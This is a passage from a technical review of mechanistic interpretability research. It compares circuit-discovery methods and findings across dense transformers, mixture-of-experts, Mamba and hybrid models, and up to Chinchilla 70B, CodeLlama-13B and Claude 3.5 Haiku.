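Xu's account of Pythia 1B also seems to differ from that of Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers throughout the Pythia family. In Pythia 1B, ablating Xu's name-mover candidates slightly improved accuracy, so Xu classes them as bystanders. But Xu chose them by attention alone, without checking that they copy names, and backup heads can compensate for the loss of real name movers, as they do in GPT-2 Small. When Xu ablated the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. We would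 expect this result if Pythia 1B had a circuit like GPT-2 Small's, including backup heads.

One of Xu's baselines conflicts with earlier work. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters predicts the right name on only 13% of IOI prompts and prefers it to the repeated name on 57%, barely better than guessing. GPT-2 Small scores above 90% in both Wang and colleagues' work and the MIB benchmark, and the similarly sized Pythia-160M also learns the task. Xu probably tested a different model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, "GPT-2 124M" is a model with GPT-2's design that was trained outside OpenAI on FineWeb, a newer web corpus. The comparison of the three larger models doesn't depend on this baseline. But Xu treated GPT-2 as unable to do the task, and so never ran the four ablations on the one model whose IOI circuit is largely known.

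Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks: greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, which means matching two people to the cities they live in. The next table shows the most damaging group of heads for each model and task.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
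| Greater-than | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | None above 1 point | Previous-token, −6 |
| Sequences | Heads chosen for attending to the current item, −38 | Heads attending to the current item, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city, after filtering, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Some of these differences are well supported. On the greater-than task, removing five heads lowers Pythia's score by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers doesn't lower it at all. Removing the equivalent heads from OLMo lowers its score by less than a point, although it reduces the margin between valid and invalid years. OLMo's 81-point drop on the sequence task is weaker evidence, because all five heads are in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowers the score by 58 points on average.

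Xu states that no two of the twelve combinations share the same main group of heads with a comparable effect. But on variable binding, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads, and lose 32 and 38 points respectively. That overlap also complicates Xu's suggestion that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on previous-token heads. OLMoE does so on three of four tasks, but it is the only mixture-of-experts model tested, and OLMo, which is not one, does so on one task.

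Induction heads recur more clearly. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ablating three or four of them removed at least 94% of each model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random pattern. Ablating the previous-token heads that feed them did the same, which fits the known two-step mechanism. However, the intact models got only 1% to 5% of these patterns right. The paper also lists identical control figures for both ablations, although the second removes two to three times as many heads, so the controls may not match the second ablation. In a related test on Pythia 1B, ablating one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, so gains in accuracy after an ablation should be interpreted cautiously.

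Each of the three models comes from a single training run. Different seeds gave different heads in Xu's small model, so a second Pythia 1B might also rely on a different kind of head. Nobody can attribute these differences to architecture or data without knowing how much two runs of the same model differ.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention determines how concentrated its circuits are. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, and Pythia does not. Venkatesh ranked the heads in three models from each family by how much ablating each one reduced performance. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, in that order, to destroy 80% of the model's performance. "Shared facts" are those that all three models in a family know.

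| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen needs fewer ablations than Pythia in every column, and the number does not rise steadily with size in either family. According to Venkatesh, Qwen needs fewer because disabling one set of keys and values affects every query head that uses it.

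That mechanism also makes the counts hard to compare. Each set serves six or seven query heads in these Qwen models, and at least some of the ablations disabled a whole set, so one ablation in Qwen could remove as many heads as six or seven ablations in Pythia. That would be enough to reverse the result on IOI, where Pythia needs only two to five, but it would not account for the 50 or more heads on shared facts.

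In two of the Qwen models, the crucial head is in the first layer on both IOI and factual recall. First-layer heads process the raw tokens, and every later layer depends on their output, so removing one may damage the model generally. Venkatesh found that ablating random middle-layer heads did no harm on IOI, but this control doesn't cover the first layer. Ablating other first-layer heads, or measuring the model's predictions on ordinary text, would test for general damage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ablation changed the logit difference on IOI from 1.37 to −1.03. If it had only erased information about the names, the difference should have ended near zero. But a damaged model might still favour the name it has seen twice, so the reversal doesn't rule out general damage. First-layer damage can't explain the IOI result for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the crucial head is in the last layer.

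The Pythia counts depend heavily on what Venkatesh measured. In Pythia-6.9B, it took four ablations to break recall of all the facts the model knew but 93 to break recall of the shared ones. For Pythia-160M, 135 is almost all of its 144 heads, so the count hardly isolates a circuit. On induction, Venkatesh needed 22 heads to account for 80% of the damage in Pythia-1.4B, measured by the model's loss, while Xu removed 94% of Pythia 1B's accuracy with three. In Venkatesh's IOI test, the Pythia models' logit differences favored the right name by only 0.29 to 0.55, whereas Xu measured 4.00 in Pythia 1B.

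Venkatesh also describes a sudden change in factual recall as Qwen grows. Venkatesh writes that Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight ablations and the larger models need one, but also writes that all three need exactly one, which matches the table. The remaining difference is that the most important head is in layer 4 of the smallest model and in layer 0 of the other two.

Even perfect measurements would not isolate the effect of attention design, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh also gave them different prompts for factual recall, using plain sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen. Venkatesh acknowledges that testing the claim requires matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Without such models, the results show that removing attention heads breaks these Qwen models more easily, but they don't explain why.

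### A similar outline in four families

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran EAP-IG on the same task in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The model has to complete a sentence with a person or a thing, depending on which is more likely to have caused the event, such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". The metric is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. Each model succeeded on 45% to 50% of the sentence pairs, and the circuits describe only those pairs.

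In every model, the study found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the behaviour. Qwen's circuit needed 1.74% of the edges, and the others needed 7% to 13%. Random sets of edges of the same size recovered almost none of the behaviour. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. Three runs on different samples gave similar circuits, with Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. The method was therefore reliable enough that the difference in circuit size is worth explaining.

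Shared keys and values are evidently not enough to make a circuit small. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 use grouped-query attention, as Qwen does, but their circuits take up about as large a share of the edges as GPT-2's. Qwen's small circuit seems to support Venkatesh's claim, but these comparisons don't test the claim directly, because MLP layers do most of the computation on this task and grouped-query attention changes only the heads.

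The circuits are similar in outline. The first MLP layer is among the most important components in each model. It seems to prepare information about the verb, which later MLP layers turn into a preference for people or things. The attention heads attend to nearly the same words whatever the verb, so they probably just move the information to the end of the sentence. Punzo and colleagues present this account as preliminary.

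Part of the resemblance may have little to do with animacy. The first MLP layer processes every token before the later layers use it, and Hanna and colleagues found that the edge leading into it was also essential for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. Two unrelated circuits could therefore both depend on this layer. Similarity in the later MLP layers would be better evidence of a common mechanism, but the study doesn't identify what those layers represent.

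The circuits also differ in how well they carry over to new versions of the task. On passive sentences from another dataset, with the same nouns as possible answers, GPT-2's circuit was right 95% of the time, Llama's 91%, Gemma's 70% and Qwen's 33%. When Punzo and colleagues also replaced the common nouns with names, accuracy ranged from 5% for GPT-2's circuit to 52% for Qwen's, although the full models still scored 84% to 94%. Which models' circuits appear to generalise best therefore depends on the version tested.

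## Do the methods work in mixture-of-experts and state-space models?

Nearly all the models discussed so far are dense transformers, which run every component on every token. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its components on each token, and a state-space model has no attention heads. Patching and ablation work in both, once researchers decide what counts as a component. Gradient estimates are less dependable. In two recent mixture-of-experts models, they missed about a third to a half of the typical effect of replacing experts, and taking more gradient samples hardly helped. There is little evidence on whether automated searches return faithful circuits in either design.

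### How a small change can switch experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single MLP with many expert subnetworks. A router scores every expert for the current token. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, with more weight on those that scored higher. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs eight of 256 experts in each such layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B runs eight of 128.

A slight change in an earlier activation changes the router's scores only slightly, but it can abruptly change which experts run. Suppose a layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher score (all figures invented). A patch moves an earlier activation a from 0 to 1. Expert A always scores 1.0, while expert B scores 0.4 + a, so the router switches from A to B when a passes 0.6. Expert A contributes 2.0 + 0.1a to the logit difference, and expert B contributes −1.0 + 0.1a.

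- *True change:* the logit difference goes from 2.0 to −0.9, a change of −2.9.
- *Gradient estimate:* the slope at a = 0 is 0.1, so the estimate is +0.1.
- *Second-order correction:* the curvature is zero, so the estimate stays at +0.1.
- *Averaged gradients:* the slope is 0.1 on both sides of the switch, so the average is 0.1 however many points it includes.

The missing −3.0 is the jump at a = 0.6. Averaging gradients works for an output that bends sharply, such as min(a, 1), but not for one that jumps. For an output f that is smooth except at a few switching points,

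f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt + (the sum of the jumps)

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, prove that the multi-step second-order correction approaches the integral alone as the steps get smaller, so the jumps remain as error.

Some switches cause only small jumps. In a layer that runs eight experts, a small change in the scores will usually replace the expert with the lowest weight, and the new expert's output may resemble the old one's. Measurements are needed to show how much the jumps matter.

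### The size of the error

Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 and Gemma4 the same 158 multiple-choice questions. At the last token of each prompt, they swapped an expert the router had chosen for one it had not, in one, two or three layers. They measured how much this changed the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest competitor, and tested how well methods based on derivatives predicted the change. These methods moved the layer's output gradually from the original to the replacement, and the routers in later layers chose experts again at every sampled point.

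On 24 of the questions, they ran 32 combinations of replacements twice, once normally and once with all other layers restricted to their original experts, though those experts' weights could still change. The table gives the results for the five-step second-order correction.

| Measure | Qwen3.6, free routing | Qwen3.6, fixed routing | Gemma4, free routing | Gemma4, fixed routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
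| Average size of the true effect (logits) | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Average error of the estimate (logits) | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Share of the true top five found | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

The replacements changed the choice of experts in at least one later layer in 92% of Qwen's cases and 84% of Gemma's. Holding those choices fixed nearly eliminates the error, while the average effect keeps about 91% of its size in Qwen and 93% in Gemma. Increasing the sampling from five steps to twenty on eight of the combinations barely reduced Qwen's error, from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

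Fixing the routing changes what researchers are measuring. The 91% compares averages over many interventions. For individual interventions in Qwen, the effects with free and fixed routing differ by 0.058 logits on average, which is more than half the size of a typical effect and close to the error of the second-order estimate. The second-order method therefore seems to predict, almost exactly, what would happen if the later routers could not respond to the intervention, although they do respond in the unmodified model.

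Xu, Zhang and colleagues built a predictor that estimates the effect of switching and adds it to a one-step second-order estimate:

1. Run the unmodified model once. Record the router scores, the outputs of the experts (including those the routers did not choose), and the derivatives that link each layer's expert output to later router scores and to the final logit difference.
2. Use these records to follow a replacement through the later layers. At each one, predict the new router scores, choose experts by the model's own rule, and pass the resulting change on.
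3. Repeat step 2 with the later choices fixed, and subtract the result from that of step 2. The difference is the estimated effect of switching.

The predictor found 79.2% of the true top five combinations in Qwen, up from 63.3% for the five-step method. Random choice would find 15.6%. In Gemma, the share rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, but that gain is about the size of its standard error. Over all 158 questions, the average error fell by 60–63% in Qwen and by 22–47% in Gemma, depending on the source of the questions.

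The predictor doesn't yet save time. For 32 combinations in Qwen, the preparation and second-order estimates took about 112 seconds, whereas running the edited model on all 32 took 2.3 seconds. The tests covered only three layers of each model and the last token position, and they used 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier runs at 16-bit precision on one set of questions, the predictor reduced the error by only 6% in Qwen and 14% in Gemma.

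These experiments replace experts, whereas a circuit search usually patches in activations from a counterfactual prompt. Patching a head can also make later routers switch experts, but the experiments don't measure how often this happens or how much error it causes. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, provides some evidence from a method closer to EAP-IG, using integrated gradients to trace OLMoE's answers back to the input tokens. The tokens' scores should add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on a blank one. The discrepancy was large when the routers could switch experts along the path between the two inputs, and much smaller when Nguyen fixed the routing. EAP-IG also blends token embeddings, so it probably has the same problem, though two matched prompts are much closer together than a prompt and a blank input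 and may cause fewer switches.

Exact patching avoids the problem because it runs the model and measures the result. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses it to test whether a single expert can serve as a node. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 repeatedly helped restore the right answer, and helped more than other active experts in that layer. In Mixtral, the set of chosen experts had a specific effect, but no single expert did. The right size of node may therefore differ even between mixture-of-experts models. Like the head ablations in OLMoE, these experiments needed no gradients. None of this work tests whether EAP or EAP-IG would find faithful circuits in a mixture-of-experts model.

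### What replaces attention heads in Mamba

A transformer's attention heads can look back at every earlier token. Mamba, the state-space model that most of this research uses, instead carries information forward in a state of fixed size. At each token t, it updates the state h with the new input x and then computes an output y:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, B_t sets how much of the input it adds, and C_t sets what it reads out. All three depend on the current token. D passes some of the input directly to the output. Suppose the state is a single number, 4, and the next input is 2. If A_t = 0.9 and B_t = 0.1, the new state is 3.8, so the layer has mostly kept the old information. If A_t = 0.1 and B_t = 0.9, the new state is 2.2, so the layer has mostly overwritten it.

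Before this update, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it. After the update, a gate scales the result, and the layer adds its output to the residual stream. Mamba has no separate MLP layers, and information passes between tokens only through the convolution and the state. But because its layers still add to a residual stream, researchers can draw the same kind of graph as for a transformer, with whole layers or parts of layers as nodes.

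### IOI in Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers. It uses a harder version of IOI, in which the prompt introduces three people and then describes two of them giving something to the third. The model answers about 96% of these prompts correctly.

Both zero ablation and patching with counterfactual activations pointed to layers 0 and 39. To find where information moves between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked every layer from passing on anything specific to the clean prompt, then lifted this block one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of unblocked layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to process each token separately most of the time.

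They then patched the convolution in layer 39 one weight vector at a time and found that it shifts each name one position forward before the state stores it. At that position, they subtracted the average activation for one name and added the average for another. This switched the model's preference to the substituted name more than 95% of the time, which suggests that the layer stores names in a linear form.

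Automated methods also ran on Mamba with little modification. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso scored edges between layers using EAP with integrated gradients and kept the smallest set that gave at least 85% accuracy. They then split the layers into parts and pruned further with ACDC. The final circuit was correct on 88% of new prompts and recovered 0.84 of the logit difference, on a scale close to the MIB benchmark's f. ACDC found the one-position shift again.

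This is encouraging, but the search was easier than in GPT-2 Small because the graph uses whole layers as nodes and has only about 1,200 edges. The circuit also isn't especially sparse. In a version that scores each token position separately, the embeddings of the names feed into 40 of the first 41 layers. The study also leaves most of the algorithm unexplained, including what happens between tokens before layer 39 and how later layers decode the answer. So we can't say whether Mamba suppresses the repeated names, as GPT-2 Small does, or works some other way.

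### Scoring each token position separately

EAP normally adds up an edge's scores over all token positions. Positional EAP, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used for Mamba, keeps a separate score for each position. Adding can make an important edge look unimportant, because scores of 100 at one token and −100 at another sum to zero. It can also inflate scores. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions totals 3 and outranks an edge that scores 2 at one position and zero elsewhere.

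Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the cancellation on IOI in GPT-2 Small. When they prevented scores of opposite sign from cancelling across positions, 17% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 4% between different samples of prompts. On greater-than, their positional circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary EAP circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Positional circuits require each position to play the same role in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues also label spans of text by role, which lets "war" and "Black Plague" count as one position.

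In Mamba, positional scores helped show where layer 39 sends its result. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed all the layer's outgoing connections except those at the last token, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

For transformers, Haklay and colleagues also score edges between positions, by estimating the effect of patching one query, key or value in an attention head. The Mamba version can't do this, because every edge in its graph stays at one position and information moves between tokens inside a layer. Scoring that movement would require a new definition of an edge.

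### Induction and factual recall

In transformers, an induction head predicts B after "A B … A" by finding the information about A that a previous-token head has copied to B's position. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) used path patching to trace the same behaviour in Mamba-130M. The state in layer 17 mattered most, and information about B entered it one position after B, where the convolution had combined A and B.

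Both designs therefore store A and B together and use the second A to look up B, although Mamba stores them one position later. Patching only the update at B's own position would miss the important one. The same delay appeared on IOI in Mamba-370M, and neither study could explain it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the two models implement the same algorithm, but acknowledge that they did not measure the similarity. The match is weak evidence at this level of description, because any model that does the task has to link A with B and retrieve B when A appears again.

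One study compared features in Mamba and Pythia-160M using sparse autoencoders, which learn to break activations down into more interpretable parts. On average, the best match in Mamba for a Pythia feature had a correlation of 0.74. The study also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, a baseline that few comparisons of circuits include, and found a correlation of 0.76. However, two models can represent the same features and still compute them differently.

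*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) compared factual recall in Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b on 400 facts. It swapped the subject of each prompt, for example Pelé for Michael Jordan, then restored activations from the original run.

- *What matched.* In both models, restoring the residual stream had a large effect at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. The output of Mamba's state-space component had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in a transformer.
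- *What had no counterpart.* In Pythia, the MLP layers have an effect at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of a Mamba layer showed this pattern. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak.
- *What they could only partly adapt.* In a transformer, researchers can block the attention from one token to another. In Mamba, the convolution and the state mix the tokens in a way that makes one token's contribution to another hard to remove. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input with an average, which hides the token from all later ones.

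The broad flow of information still resembled that in GPT models, but this cruder test could not isolate the last token's role. Sen Sharma and colleagues restored ten layers at a time when patching individual components, so their results identify regions of the model rather than particular layers.

### Choosing components in newer state-space models

Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, which look like natural nodes for a circuit. Each head has a single gate that controls how strongly a token enters the state. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested whether the heads whose gates respond most selectively to the start of a text are the ones that matter there. In Mamba-2 2.7B, ablating these heads, about 5% of the total, did substantial damage. But ablating a second set of highly active heads had at least as large an effect, although the two sets of 254 shared only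 13 heads.

The heads' importance also did not come from the signal Jiang and Zhang had used to choose them. Disturbing the gate's response to the input changed the model's loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In the original Mamba, where they used single channels as components, the selected channels matched the causally important ones more closely. A method for choosing components can therefore fail to transfer even between two versions of one architecture.

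*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces heads with "activation subspaces" derived from the hidden states. Amplifying selected subspaces improved benchmark scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models. However, the selection is not very helpful for finding a small circuit, because it kept 668 of 768 candidates in Mamba-130M.

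### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with a few ordinary attention layers. Recent open models such as Qwen3.5 use this design, but few circuit studies have examined it. Earlier research traced retrieval in hybrids to a small number of attention heads. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) say they know of no previous study that separated the roles of the two layer types in retrieval.

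Zeng and colleagues gave models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, each attention layer follows three recurrent layers, which they treat as one block. They tested each block by removal, which sets its recurrent output to zero, and by transplanting, which copies in its last-token output from a prompt that asks about a different key.

Removing the block just before attention layer 19 left accuracy at 100%, suggesting that the block was dispensable, but transplanting its output from another prompt made the model answer that prompt's question 99% of the time. Zeng and colleagues found that this block builds the query that layer 19 uses to look up the right entry. Without the block, layer 19's attention to that entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers recovered the answer. Such self-repair can evidently make ablation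 results misleading in hybrids, as it does in transformers.

Testing one layer at a time also failed, since transplanting any single layer of the block never changed the answer. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the whole block reduced accuracy to 13%, but removing only its most important layer reduced it to 90%. A search that scores layers individually could easily miss the block. Zeng and colleagues designed their tests around this one task, so the results do not show whether EAP-IG or ACDC would find the same circuit.

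They repeated the experiment in six Qwen3.5 models. The figures below appear to be averages over three prompt formats.

| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers changed by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.34 | 0.75 |

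In the dense models, removing blocks generally does less damage as size increases. The trend on IOI in Pythia was the opposite, with larger models making up for less of the loss, which is another reason not to expect one rule for how redundancy changes with scale. In the two largest models, transplanting a single block could not redirect the answer, so Zeng and colleagues had to transplant several together. The mixture-of-experts model depends on its blocks much more than the 27B model does, but one such model isn't enough to tell whether its experts are the reason.

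Zeng and colleagues also tested recurrence directly by moving the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B into a model from another family, IBM's Granite 4.0 1B, which uses Mamba-2 for its recurrent layers. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations but changed neither model's weights. Granite's accuracy was 92% with the Qwen block and 1% with no block. It was at most 28% when they used only a linear map or switched off the recurrent part of the Qwen block, so the translation alone can't explain the result. The reverse swap gave 95% accuracy.

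This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar descriptions of two circuits, because one model's component does the other's job. The swap worked less well between larger models. Qwen3.5-9B's block restored Granite 4.0 7B to 94%, but Granite's blocks brought Qwen only to 46%, compared with 35% with its block removed and 75% intact. For this test, they cut Qwen off after layer 19 so that later layers could not compensate. Granite 4.0 7B spreads the computation over two blocks with an attention layer between them, and the swap left that layer out.

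## What has been shown on the largest models?

Above 10 billion parameters, the evidence is mostly case studies. Tests of AtP* in Pythia-12B and of expert switching in two mixture-of-experts models measured how well estimates match exact effects, but did not produce a circuit for a task. Researchers have found whole or partial circuits in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, Meta's CodeLlama-13B and Anthropic's deployed Claude models, using a different method in each. In Chinchilla and CodeLlama, they were better able to locate important components than to explain them. The work on Claude uses components that are easier to interpret, but studies them in an approximate copy of the model.

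### Multiple choice in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large test, studying how Chinchilla 70B answers exam questions with four options labelled A to D. The model has 5,120 attention heads (80 layers of 64), compared with 144 in GPT-2 Small.

To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to work out which option is right and then give its letter. Chinchilla 7B can't do the second part. It scored 26% when graded on the letter, which is about chance, and 32% when graded on the text of the answer. The 70B model scored 68% on the letter and 65% on the text. It was also the only one to beat chance on artificial questions that required no knowledge, only picking the option that matched a given word. Nobody could therefore have worked out the circuit for giving the letter in a smaller Chinchilla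 model first. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the step from the answer to its letter, on six topics where the 70B model did well.

They found the components near the output as follows:

1. Measure each component's direct effect, meaning how far its own output raises the right letter's logit above the average for the four letters. Because outputs add up in the residual stream, this takes no extra runs of the model.
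2. Keep the components with the largest direct effects. Just 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the total positive effect.
3. Patch each of the 45 separately, using its activation from a question with a different answer, to measure its total effect, including any effect through later components.
4. Patch all 45 together.

The joint patch recovered most of the model's performance. When activations from one question were patched into a run on another, the model usually gave the first question's answer letter. But these components are close to the output, so the patch may only transfer an answer the model has already computed. The result doesn't show how the model arrived at that answer.

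The individual patches were harder to interpret. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not explain. They suspected that later layers might weaken overconfident predictions, and that backup components might distort some other results. One head in layer 24 had an unexpectedly large total effect. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where later heads use it.

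Those later heads include the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Other later heads attend mainly to one letter, regardless of the answer, or spread their attention over all four.

Lieberum and colleagues then studied how a correct letter head identifies the right letter. They compressed the head's queries and keys to three dimensions without reducing its performance. The keys for A, B, C and D formed separate clusters, and the query pointed towards the cluster for the right answer. This suggested that the head identifies the letter by its position in the list.

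The heads apparently rely partly on an item's place in the list and partly on the particular letters used as labels. Changing the punctuation or removing the opening sentence made no significant difference. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, as measured by the model's loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed not to contribute.

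Finding the components scaled better than explaining what they do. Standard techniques identified a small group of attention heads in a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small, but the explanation of what those heads compute only partly held when the labels changed.

### Learning a mask for CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searched for a complete circuit rather than its final stage. Edge Pruning gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge passes on its clean value, at 0 its counterfactual value, and in between a mixture of the two. The model's own weights stay fixed while the method learns the masks:

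1. Run the model with the current mixtures, and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's.
2. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to reduce the divergence. At the same time, apply a penalty that pushes masks towards zero, and raise the target share of removed edges as training continues.
3. Set each mask to 0 or 1 using a threshold such as 0.5. The edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

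During training, the method adds random noise to the masks, stretches their range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and clips them back, so that many can reach exactly 0 or 1. Each node also has its own mask, which can remove all of the node's outgoing edges at once. Without these node masks, the method had difficulty reaching very small circuits.

Edge Pruning's masks change together, so they can capture some of the joint effects that EAP misses. This helped on a version of IOI with 30 sentence patterns in GPT-2 Small. With 200 training examples and about 3.4% of the edges, the circuit's KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP.

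Bhaskar and colleagues studied CodeLlama-13B on true-or-false expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They used prompts with an instruction to find one circuit and prompts with three worked examples to find another. The table gives each circuit's accuracy and how often its answer matched the full model's.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Match, instruction | Match, examples |
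|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| From instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| From example prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges but comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the prompts used to find it. The two circuits share 653 edges, while random sets of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The circuits also differ, since the instruction circuit scores 15 points below the full model on prompts with examples.

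The circuit and the model have similar accuracies but sometimes give different answers. If both always answer "True" or "False", the figures imply that the circuit from example prompts matches about 94% of the model's correct answers but only 69% of its errors. EAP-IG circuits for Gemma showed the same weakness on science questions. A circuit that performs a task accurately may therefore be a poor guide to the causes of the model's errors.

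Bhaskar and colleagues had fewer ways to check their CodeLlama result than they had in small models. Edge Pruning had perfectly recovered the circuits of two compiled Tracr models, but nobody knows the right circuit for this task in CodeLlama. The team also did not run ACDC or EAP on CodeLlama. ACDC would have been impractical because it took more than five hours on IOI in GPT-2 Small with 200 examples, and CodeLlama has about 120 times as many edges and 110 times as many parameters. If the time grows in proportion to both, the same search would take about eight years on one H100 GPU. EAP needs far fewer passes, so comparing it with Edge Pruning would have been more realistic.

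Edge Pruning used 32 H100 GPUs, partly because it has to store the output of every earlier component separately instead of storing only the sum. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region of the circuit but left most of it uninterpreted.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are hard to interpret partly because each component does many unrelated jobs. Even single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built circuits from features, which are learned components that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas". They developed the method on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

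They obtained the features by training a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate an MLP layer while using only a few active features at a time. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

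a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

The learned matrix E converts the residual stream into features, and the learned matrix D converts the features into MLP outputs. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ and the real one, and penalizes having many active features.

The replacement model is a copy of the original in which the transcoder's outputs replace the MLP layers and the attention layers stay the same. The table shows results for the largest transcoder trained on each model.

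| Measure | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same top next token as the original | 50% | – |

The 50% figure is for the 18-layer model, so we can't infer from it how often a replacement model for Haiku would match Haiku. The test was also fairly demanding, because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Reconstruction error is nearly twice as large for Haiku as for the 18-layer model, although Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features. With only two models, we can't say how much of that difference comes from model size.

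### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

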